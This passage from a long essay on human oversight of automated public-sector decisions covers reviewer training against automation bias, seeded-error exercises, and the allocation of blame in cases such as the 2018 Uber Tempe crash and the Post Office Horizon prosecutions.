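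**next ceiling = 1 + *λ* × (share of cases in which the expected ceiling is high enough)**

Here *λ* is how far above plain compensation the courts would go if they recognised the interest in every case. If everyone expects courts to award only the actual loss (a ceiling of 1), the promise never works and the ceiling stays at 1. For England, Bauer calculates a tipping point of 1.77. Expectations above it rise towards a high ceiling, and expectations below it fall back to 1.

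A long withdrawal of insurance could leave companies unable to pay larger sums and so push the ceiling below that point. In one simulation, the ceiling fell below it within three periods and was still at 1 when insurance had been back for thirty periods. A one-period withdrawal did no lasting damage.

The danger in this model is that penalties are too small to support real oversight. It doesn't cover penalties on individual reviewers, who might reverse every decision if the penalty were very large. It also rests on strong assumptions. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised this interest, and chose the model's figures from legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from market data. The model also assumes that every contract asks for the highest penalty the courts might allow. Companies could avoid much of the problem by making the human fallback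 a separate duty in the contract. A benefits claimant has no such contract, but any penalty for poor oversight still has to be larger when failures are discovered less often.

### Workload limits, second reviewers and protection from reprisal

The EDPS recommends in its checklist that reviewers have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during review. This gives reviewers time, but it doesn't help with a manager who dislikes overrides. It also reduces the number of reviews unless the office hires more people. If the benefits office's reviewers catch eight errors in ten, their 5,000 half-hour reviews prevent about 1,333 wrongful stops. At 45 minutes each, they would review only 3,333 stops and could prevent at most about 1,111 wrongful ones, even if they caught every error. Keeping all 5,000 reviews at the longer time would take another 1,250 hours. A limit is most valuable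 where reviewers are so rushed that they catch almost nothing, as may happen to content moderators who have to judge a post within seconds.

The EDPS also recommends that more than one person check high-stakes decisions. The second reviewer can check the first one's decision, or both can decide without seeing each other's answer. The sequential version takes less reviewer time, but it can discourage overrides if only they need a second signature, because overriding then takes more effort than approving.

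Having two reviewers decide separately, with a third to settle disagreements, avoids this. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly overturns 5% of correct outputs, and that their mistakes are independent. Together they catch about 90% of errors and wrongly overturn fewer than 1% of correct outputs. Compared with a single reviewer, this corrects about 32 more wrongful stops and avoids about 28 mistaken overrides per 1,000 stops. These gains are worth roughly €75,000, and the 1,170 extra reviews cost €47,000.

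Second reviews seem worthwhile when the office has enough staff. When it doesn't, the same 1,170 reviews would catch more errors, about 312, if the office used them on stops that nobody had looked at. Second reviewers therefore make most sense for decisions that back pay can't repair. They also need to be truly independent, because two Michigan investigators who both averaged a claimant's wages would have reached the same wrong answer.

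A no-reprisal rule directly addresses the consequences a reviewer faces for a mistaken override, and it is easy to write. The EDPS considers it essential that reviewers don't fear explicit or implicit consequences for overriding. Implicit ones are harder to prevent, since a manager who wouldn't discipline a reviewer for an override can still give them a poor appraisal for being slow. Complete immunity would go too far, because a reviewer who faced no consequences for mistakes and gained a little from each success would override on the slightest doubt. The benefits office could protect any override that rests on recorded evidence, such as the payslip, and judge it by what the reviewer knew at the time. It should judge approvals by the same standard, so that approving is no longer the safer choice for the reviewer.

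The EDPS recommends these measures without evidence of how much each one helps, so the office would have to check for itself. It could compare the performance appraisals of reviewers whose audited decisions are equally accurate but who override at different rates. If those who override more get worse appraisals, the no-reprisal rule isn't working.

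## Training reviewers to intervene

A reviewer can have enough time, a secure job and a clear right to override, and still approve a bad decision. For example, the claimant's December wages were paid late, so the software counted €1,800 of income for January and stopped her payment. One reviewer might approve the stop because they don't know that the software counts wages in the month they are paid. Another might know this but miss the two January paydays in the file. A third might notice them but be unsure whether a payslip justifies an override or whom to tell about the fault. A fourth might never have worked out a claim without the software, and so be unable to say what the payment should be.

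Training has to address all four problems, and a method that solves one may not help with the others. A short lecture can explain how the software treats wages, but reviewers need to practice on files that contain mistakes to learn to notice them. The EDPS wants training to cover how the system works, examples of its failures, the procedures and tools for responding, and whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. It cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots didn't understand the automated systems they relied on well enough to cope when those systems failed.

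### Warnings, orders and experience of failure

Telling people to check a system has little effect. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 144 students fly a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Six times, the aid gave a false instruction that contradicted the gauges or map, which the students knew were always right. Students told that they *could* check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of the six false instructions. Those told that they *must* check it followed 3.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

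A third group also learned about two mistakes people make with such aids: following a wrong instruction and missing an event that the aid doesn't announce. They followed 43% of the false instructions (2.59 on average), about a third fewer than the first group. The explanation didn't reduce missed events. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor adding a second crew member reduced either kind of mistake. The pairs watched the same screen together, so this isn't evidence against having two reviewers decide separately.

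Making people answer for their performance may not help much either. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator, but this didn't significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

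Experiencing an automation failure in training seems to work better than being warned about one. Psychologists in Berlin have tested this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raises the alarm when something breaks and suggests a diagnosis, which participants can check by opening the relevant readings. In the group's early work, people who had encountered false diagnoses during training checked later ones more thoroughly than people who had only been warned. The experience reduced complacency (insufficient checking) but didn't guarantee that they would reject a wrong diagnosis.

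Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), then tested what happens when the aid misses a fault, using 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. They told all the students that the aid could fail, and during training they also gave half of them two faults that the aid didn't announce. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had met such failures in training. At the second miss the figures were 22% and 18%, probably because the first had given the warned group the same experience. In a benefits office, reviewers who had only been warned would get that experience from a real case, where overlooking the error would harm a claimant.

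The benefit was also narrow. At the end of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis, a kind of failure that none of the students had seen in training. 74% of them accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. A benefits office that trains its reviewers only on wrongly stopped payments could therefore leave them as likely as untrained reviewers to accept wrong approvals.

A larger experiment gives more confidence in the main result. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students who had all been warned to cross-check every diagnosis. Nine of the 44 who hadn't yet seen the aid fail accepted a wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already seen one failure. Five of these 11 students had opened every reading they needed to spot the mistake, and would have looked careful in a log of the documents a reviewer opened. But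 four of the five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in.

These sessions lasted up to two hours, so they can't show whether the effect lasts through six months of correct outputs. The participants were also students whose decisions affected no one else. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weak or no automation bias in the studies it covered where experts did tasks close to their real jobs. But in the mammogram experiment mentioned earlier, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

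The experiments suggest that practice with failures can make reviewers accept wrong recommendations considerably less often. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an older review, concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which is right if "prevent" means "eliminate."

### Evidence from newer AI tools

Recent studies mostly agree that automation bias persists with language models, even among trained professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with doctors who had taken AI training and could choose whether to consult the model. According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, doctors who received wrong advice in three of six cases averaged 73.3% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. The newsletter's conclusion that this isn't an education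 problem goes too far, because both groups had the training. The trial shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable, but not whether untrained ones would have done worse.

The wording of a warning may matter. In experiments with a medical task, Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that stressing how often an AI system is wrong protected people better than stressing how often it is right. The benefits office should therefore tell new reviewers that a third of the stops are wrong, rather than that the software is 97% accurate.

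The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested data labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Training can do little about the effect of extra work while an override takes half an hour longer than an approval.

Results are more mixed for "cognitive forcing", which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. The usual method is to make them record their own judgement before they see the system's. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in tasks with a single decision. However, three forcing methods failed in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent. The failure was clearest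 among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Gentler versions have also had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plan during writing tasks. An exercise focused on the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people received only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest. They relied less on wrong suggestions than people with no explanation, but more than people with a full one.

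A drawback of deciding first is that people may then trust the system whenever it agrees with them. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when they matched their own judgement. If a reviewer and the software both wrongly classify a lodger as a partner, the reviewer may take the match as confirmation.

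The method also needs some adapting to the benefits office. Most cases that reach a reviewer are proposals to stop a benefit, so the reviewer can guess the hidden output just from having the file. The office could instead hide the software's income figure and ask the reviewer to work out January's income from the payslips. This should take only a few minutes, and it forces the reviewer to look at the evidence that matters. When the screen then shows €1,800 beside the reviewer's €900, the mistake is hard to overlook.

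### Why people miss rare errors

People are poor at finding things that seldom appear, a tendency called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, with Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools, much as an airport screener searches X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

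People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report something. Some misses may also be slips. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, since many had noticed the target just after pressing "no". Letting reviewers withdraw an approval within a few minutes would be an easy precaution.

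In the benefits office, the effect should be strongest for approvals, because only about 1% of them are wrong. It shouldn't matter much for stops while a third of them are wrong, but it would start to matter if better software cut that share to 2%. The exact percentages won't carry over, because reading a claim for half an hour isn't much like glancing at a picture. Some extra caution about flagging cases is also sensible when errors are rare, unless missing an error does much more harm than checking a correct case.

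Airports counter the effect with Threat Image Projection. While a screener examines X-rays of real bags, the software occasionally inserts a realistic image of a fictional threat, and the screener learns immediately whether they caught it. The EDPS recommends the idea for people who oversee automated decisions, but gives no figures on how well it works. Wolfe's group later found in the laboratory that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses once the targets became rare again, which lends the idea some support. Feedback probably matters as much as frequency, because a reviewer who approves a wrongful stop in ordinary work may never hear about it.

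### Seeding known errors without harming anyone

The benefits office could do something similar, but it should never put a false output into a real claimant's file, because a reviewer who missed it would cause the harm that the exercise is meant to prevent. It could build the exercises from old claims instead:

1. Choose closed claims with a settled answer, either from an appeal or because two specialists reached the same result separately. Change the names, dates and amounts so that nobody can recognise the claimant.
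2. Put the copy in the reviewers' ordinary queue, but keep it out of the payment system, so that no decision on it can affect anyone's money.
3. If the reviewer tries to phone an employer or claimant, block the call and show what the person would have said.
4. When the reviewer has decided, reveal that the case was an exercise and show the evidence that settled it.
5. Leave the case out of the office's statistics on errors and overrides.

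Reviewers should know that the office mixes exercises in with real cases, but not which ones are exercises. Half of the exercises should have correct outputs. Otherwise, reviewers will learn that anything resembling an exercise is wrong, and they may start overturning sound decisions in real cases.

The exercises are harmless only if the office pays for the extra time they take. Suppose ten reviewers each get 20 exercises a year, at half an hour per exercise. The 200 exercises would take 100 hours. If that time came out of real reviews, the office would check 200 fewer stops, of which about 67 would be wrong. Reviewers who catch eight errors in ten would have prevented about 53 of those.

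A score should count both good and bad overrides, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends for tests of how well people work with AI.

Suppose the office sets a test of 40 cases, 20 with wrong outputs and 20 with correct ones. To pass, a reviewer must catch at least 14 of the wrong outputs and overturn no more than two of the correct ones. Chance plays a part with so few cases:

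| Reviewer's true ability | Passes at the first attempt | Passes within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors, overturns 5% of correct outputs | 84% | 98% |
| Catches 60% of errors, overturns 10% of correct outputs | 17% | 31% |

Allowing one retake with new cases therefore protects most good reviewers from failing through bad luck and still stops most of the weaker ones. Anyone who fails twice should get more practice and work with a colleague until they pass. The office should also check whether the reviewer chose the right next step, such as asking for a payslip or reporting a fault that has appeared three times. It can compare results for different kinds of failure across the whole team, since one person reviews too few cases of each kind to show much.

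### What happens to skills that nobody uses

Seeded cases test whether a reviewer can check the software, but a reviewer may also have to decide without it, for instance when it is suspended. Bainbridge worried that the ability to do so fades. The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies.

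The researchers looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, either in the three months before their centres introduced it or in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. With this many patients, a fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be pure chance.

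The cause is disputed. The researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed. The patients may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments didn't capture. Critics also pointed out that the centres' workload had grown. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. Three months also seems a short time for doctors to lose a skill they had practised thousands of times. They may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse. The study is a good reason to monitor unaided performance, but it doesn't establish how fast skills fade.

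New staff, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice, but 17% worse in exams taken without it, than students who had never used it. A benefits office that hires people straight into reviewing could have the same problem, and their good results with the software would hide it.

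Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that wasn't possible. The benefits office can do the equivalent easily, because a claim can wait an extra half hour. A reviewer who handles 500 cases a year could decide a random 25 of them, including approvals, from the original documents before seeing the software's output. These can be the same cases the office uses to measure how much the output influences its reviewers.

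The practice would also show whether reviewers' skills were fading, provided the independent audit team checks their answers. If the ten reviewers' unaided accuracy fell from 90% one year to 80% the next, the drop across 250 cases would be about three times the usual chance variation. One reviewer's 25 cases would be too few to show a change of that size.

### A programme for the benefits office

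A reasonable programme for each reviewer might look like this:

| When | What the reviewer does | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before handling real claims | Works out ten claims by hand, learns how the software treats income, and practises on 12 failures, including wrongful stops, wrong approvals and missing records | 15 |
| Before working alone | Takes the 40-case test, with all the evidence already in the file | 10 |
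| During the year | Decides 20 seeded cases | 10 |
| During the year | Decides 25 real claims unaided | 12.5 extra |
| Every six months | Attends a half-day refresher on errors that reviewers recently missed | 8 |
| Before each software update | Practises on cases that the old and new versions decide differently | 3 |

With one update a year, the programme takes 33.5 hours per reviewer after the initial training and test. For ten reviewers that is 335 hours, or 13% of the office's 2,500 review hours. If the office doesn't hire anyone to make up the time, its reviewers will check 4,330 stops instead of 5,000. If they caught 60% of errors before the programme, they would have to catch about 69% to prevent as many wrongful stops as before.

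A gain of that size is plausible. In Skitka's experiment, a brief explanation raised the share of false instructions that students rejected from 36% to 57%. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, one earlier failure raised the share of participants who rejected a wrong diagnosis from 80% to 95%. But no study here measured benefit reviewers over a year, so the office should test its own staff before and after training, using different cases each time.

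An office can easily neglect to train reviewers before a software update. Suppose it fixes the late-wages fault, so the software now assigns wages to the month the claimant earned them. A reviewer who has learned to distrust any file with two wage payments in one month will keep overriding the software on those files, and will now replace correct decisions with wrong ones. Before each update, the office should run its library of exercises through the new version, remove the failures that no longer occur and add any new ones. If the software uses a language model that another company can change at any time, the office needs a contract that requires notice of changes.

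### The EDPS checklist and the AI-literacy duty

Most of the programme's elements also appear in the EDPS checklist. The EDPS asks for mandatory initial training, exercises based on known failures, training about automation bias, periodic tests without the system, and simulated anomalies wherever these won't affect individuals or impair the operators' performance. It also tells institutions to reconsider their oversight procedures whenever they update a system, because new logic can make earlier training obsolete.

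The checklist doesn't set a pass mark or specify how often any of this should happen. It recommends measuring the accuracy and speed of operators' responses to simulated anomalies. Speed is a doubtful measure for a benefits office, where the right response is often a phone call, which reviewers may skip if they know someone is timing them. But the checklist also includes things the programme above lacks, such as ethical training, rotating staff between tasks, and training in oversight for senior managers. Training senior managers could be very useful, because a manager who had tried the 40-case test would probably find it harder to believe that a proper review takes five minutes.

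Article 4 of the AI Act sets a separate duty on AI literacy. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI for the systems they used. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a weaker version, in which it and the member states would only encourage such measures. The EU amended the duty in 2026, so an office should check older training advice against the current text.

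Even the original wording didn't prescribe a syllabus, test or pass mark. An office could plausibly have complied by running a course on how language models work, without showing anyone an example of a wrongly stopped payment. The training duty in Article 26 will be closer to what reviewers need, once it applies.

### Whether training shifts a design fault onto staff

An office that understands a failure well enough to build a training exercise from it may also be able to fix it. The income rule wrongly stopped 60 payments in January. Reviewers who catch eight errors in ten would restore 48 of them after 30 hours of work, and 12 people would lose their money. An automatic check for two wage payments from one employer would catch all 60. If the office trains reviewers to notice this fault instead of fixing the rule, it makes them responsible for a mistake it has decided not to repair.

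The objection is convincing for faults that are known and easy to fix, but less so for the weeks before a fix is ready, or for facts that no record contains, such as a claimant's reason for missing an appointment. Reviewers will still need training for those situations.

Undiscovered faults are harder to prepare for because, as Bainbridge pointed out, a simulator can't reproduce them. Practice with known failures may not help much, since the students who learned to catch missed alarms still accepted a false diagnosis. Training on a wide range of failures, and on habits such as comparing the software's income figure with a payslip, might carry over better, but the Berlin experiments didn't test that.

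The office should therefore record who must repair each failure in its training library and set a deadline. If the deadline passes and the errors continue, the office should suspend the rule.

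## Who is blamed when oversight fails

Training reviewers to spot a fault also makes it easier to blame them for missing it. Suppose the claimant with the late December wages loses her flat, and a journalist asks the benefits office who stopped her payment. The log records a reviewer's name, a time and a click on "approve", but not that the reviewer had a minute and a half for the file or that the office had known about the faulty income rule for months.

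In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Elish named this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water in the steam generators, and the tank that operators used to estimate it gave a false reading. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

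Human operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known, and that the accidents became public only after a months-long inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A benefits reviewer is easier to blame than those technicians, because the payslip was in the file and anyone can say afterwards that the reviewer should have noticed it.

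Two related ideas are easy to confuse with Elish's. The first is the *responsibility gap*, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. If a machine learns from experience, perhaps nobody can predict or control it well enough to deserve blame for what it does. The second is *scapegoating*, in which someone who deserves blame escapes it because it falls on another person.

| | Who deserves the blame | Who gets it |
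|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody | Possibly nobody |
| Scapegoating | Someone who escapes it | Someone else |
| Moral crumple zone | Possibly others, but the person nearest the failure deserves little of it | The person nearest the failure |

A moral crumple zone can occur together with either of the others. It can arise without anyone intending it, because the design of the job can leave one person present at every failure. The EDPS warns against adding a person to a process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

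### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructed the final seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

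| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched between "vehicle" and "other". It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. |
| 2.6 | It reclassified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path. |
| 1.5 | It reclassified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her. |
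| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the wheel. The car was travelling at 39 mph. |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous locations, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. The software also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

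Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software gave the operator no warning when the delay began. It limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and if that could no longer prevent a collision, it wouldn't brake hard to reduce the impact. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. Braking instantly at that limit would have cut the speed at impact to roughly 17 mph.

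The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and that the brakes weren't built to choose between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its emergency braking on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

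While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her last glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. According to a 2022 *Wired* article by Lauren Smiley, her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to the show and had been checking work messages on another phone.

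The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against inattention, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, but readers can easily mistake a finding of "probable cause" against one person for a verdict.

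Uber's test division had no corporate safety plan, and it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (five months before the crash, according to Streetsblog USA). A camera filmed the operators, so Uber could have found out whether Vasquez had looked at her phone on earlier trips, but the company rarely checked how operators behaved. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, had never received a reprimand, and had earned an award for her overall performance.

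After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made the Volvo's emergency braking available. It told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). The company had therefore been relying on an operator to make up for faults it could fix.

Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and didn't rule out charges against the operator. Uber reached a private settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter that month. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only person to face criminal charges, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three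 years of supervised probation.

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had real control over the outcome, since she could have looked up and braked. But she was the only person prosecuted for a death that also depended on several of the company's decisions.

### The Post Office prosecutions

The people who ran branches of the British Post Office had little control over its accounting software, Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied. Horizon sometimes showed cash shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office treated these as the branch operators' losses and demanded the money. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting on the basis of Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

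Post Office branch operators couldn't inspect the Horizon software. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024.

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the Horizon accounting system could make errors, so this wasn't a responsibility gap. The branch operators used the system but had no duty to oversee it. They took the blame because the shortfalls appeared in their accounts.

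### Whether blame belongs with those who set the conditions

These cases suggest a general argument:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they knew or should have known about the risk, and could have prevented it.
2. A reviewer without time, information or authority lacks that knowledge or control.
3. So the reviewer doesn't deserve blame for the harm.
4. The people who set the reviewer's time, information and authority did have that knowledge and control.
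5. So the blame belongs with them.

The first premise is sound if it covers earlier choices. A drunk driver may have little control at the moment of a crash, but we blame him for drinking before he drove. Similarly, Vasquez had chosen to look away from the road, so she didn't know Herzberg was in it. The philosopher Holly Smith called this "culpable ignorance" in 1983. A reviewer who had time to open a payslip but didn't can't use ignorance of its contents as an excuse.

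The premise is about blame, not compensation. The law can make an office repay a claimant even if nobody there did anything wrong, so she can still get money when there is a responsibility gap.

The second premise treats time, information and authority as things that a reviewer either has or lacks, but most reviewers have some of each. A reviewer with 90 seconds might still notice two paydays in January, and one who can't override a decision might be able to report the fault. How much we can expect of reviewers also depends on what they would risk by acting. Poland's job-centre clerks, for example, had reason to fear their supervisors. A reviewer's share of the blame should shrink as these obstacles grow, but it reaches zero only in extreme cases.

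The fourth premise is the most doubtful because different people often set different conditions. Uber's engineers relied on an attentive operator when they delayed the braking. Whoever removed the second operator may have relied on the software. Possibly nobody realised how little protection the two decisions together left. But a company that tests cars on public roads should have someone whose job is to check for this, and Uber's leaders could have appointed one. They deserve blame for not doing so, though less than if they had known the danger and ignored it.

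The conclusion also assumes a fixed amount of blame, so that any blame the managers deserve reduces the reviewer's share. Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office approves 100 wrongful stops without reading any of them. A careful reviewer with half an hour for each file would have caught 80. But the office allowed only a minute and a half, in which the same careful reviewer would have caught only ten. Replacing the negligent reviewer would therefore have protected ten people, and protecting the other 70 would also have required more time. The office can fairly discipline the reviewer, but it can't use the reviewer's negligence to explain all 80 losses.

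In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have prevented the fatal crash on her own. The Volvo's automatic braking or a second operator might also have prevented it. Vasquez was negligent to watch a show at the wheel, but that and Uber's decisions were both serious failures, and neither excuses the other.

### Honest errors, risky habits and recklessness

*Just culture* is an approach to mistakes at work that developed in aviation and later spread to health care. Its aim is to make people willing to report their errors without giving them complete immunity. A version that David Marx developed for health care distinguishes three kinds of behaviour, which in the benefits office might look like this:

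| Behaviour | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A reviewer misreads the date on a payslip. | Support the reviewer, and make the date easier to read. |
| Risky habit | A reviewer stops opening payslips because the queue is long and nothing seems to go wrong. | Find out what encourages the habit, change it and coach the reviewer. |
| Recklessness | A reviewer knows that many of the stops are wrong, and approves the whole queue unread to leave early. | Discipline the reviewer. |

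The classification depends on the choice the person made, not on how much harm followed. If two reviewers misread the same kind of date, and one claimant borrows money from her sister while the other loses her flat, both reviewers made an honest error. An office that punished only the second reviewer would mostly be punishing bad luck, and its staff would learn to hide their mistakes.

The psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test to help with the classification, in which the investigator asks whether other people with the same training might well have done the same thing in the same situation. If most of the office's reviewers had stopped opening payslips, the habit would be better evidence about the office's workload than about any one reviewer.

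Vasquez is a hard case under this test. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so many operators in her place might have let their attention drift. But streaming a show while responsible for a moving car goes well beyond drifting attention, and she had been driving for less than an hour that shift when the crash happened. Her distraction looks to me like at least a serious risky habit, and a reasonable person could call it reckless.

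### Who draws the line

If reasonable people can disagree about where an act belongs, it matters who decides. In a 2009 paper, *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?*, Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, argued that somebody with power draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, rather than finding it in the act itself. They usually do so after learning how badly things turned out.

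Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in a plea bargain with prosecutors. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so her plea put her conduct in the most serious of the three categories, recklessness. No court decided whether removing the second operator was an honest error, a risky habit or reckless.

Critics can object that just culture lets senior officials escape blame, because managers usually classify their staff's behaviour and seldom their own. In a scheme like Robodebt, the managers who had set the targets for debt notices could have ended up judging the staff who rushed to meet them. Describing what happened as a "system failure" can also suggest that no individual did anything wrong.

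One reply is that the same categories work well for managers. Suppose a manager cuts the time for a review from half an hour to five minutes. If a careful trial had suggested that accuracy would hold up, the cut was an honest error. A manager who never looks at the audits has a risky habit. One who reads that a third of the confirmed stops are wrong, and keeps the five-minute limit anyway, is reckless. The evidence is in budgets, emails and audit reports, so an investigator has to ask for those as well as the reviewer's log.

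An office can also give the job of classifying decisions to a panel instead of its managers. The panel could include an independent chair, a working reviewer and someone who represents claimants, and it could classify each decision before learning what happened to the claimant. Since 2016, UK banks have had to record which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business, and regulators can act against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A benefits office could similarly name a director responsible for its software, who would then find it harder to blame the system.

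Dekker himself gives less importance to the line. He prefers to ask who has been hurt, what they need and whose obligation it is to meet that need. These questions are good because they include the claimant, whom the three categories leave out. But a claimant may need a particular person to answer for the decision, as many of the Post Office's former branch operators have asked. An independent panel could misuse its power too, but I would still trust it more than a manager who has an interest in the result.

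### Liability between developers and deployers

Responsibility can also move between organisations before it reaches any reviewer. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Deployers often have less power and fewer resources than developers, and aren't in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) adds that the UK laws that could cover AI apply mainly at the point of deployment.

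Software isn't a legal person in English law, so liability for the harm it causes has to fall on a person or an organisation. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* describes a draft statement in which the Taskforce, a group of legal experts, says that contracts are the main and often the only basis for dividing liability between companies in the supply chain. A developer might agree to cover a deployer's losses, or it might cap or exclude its own liability.

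Suppose a provider sells the same benefits software to 20 offices. There is a 10% chance that it contains a serious fault, which would cost each office €200,000 in compensation. The provider could find the fault with a €100,000 test before release. An office would have to spend €60,000 to find it alone. The contract caps the provider's liability at €20,000 for each office:

| | Expected loss from the fault | Cost of testing |
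|---|---|---|
| Provider, with the cap | €40,000 | €100,000 |
| Each office, with the cap | €18,000 | €60,000 |
| Provider, without the cap | €400,000 | €100,000 |

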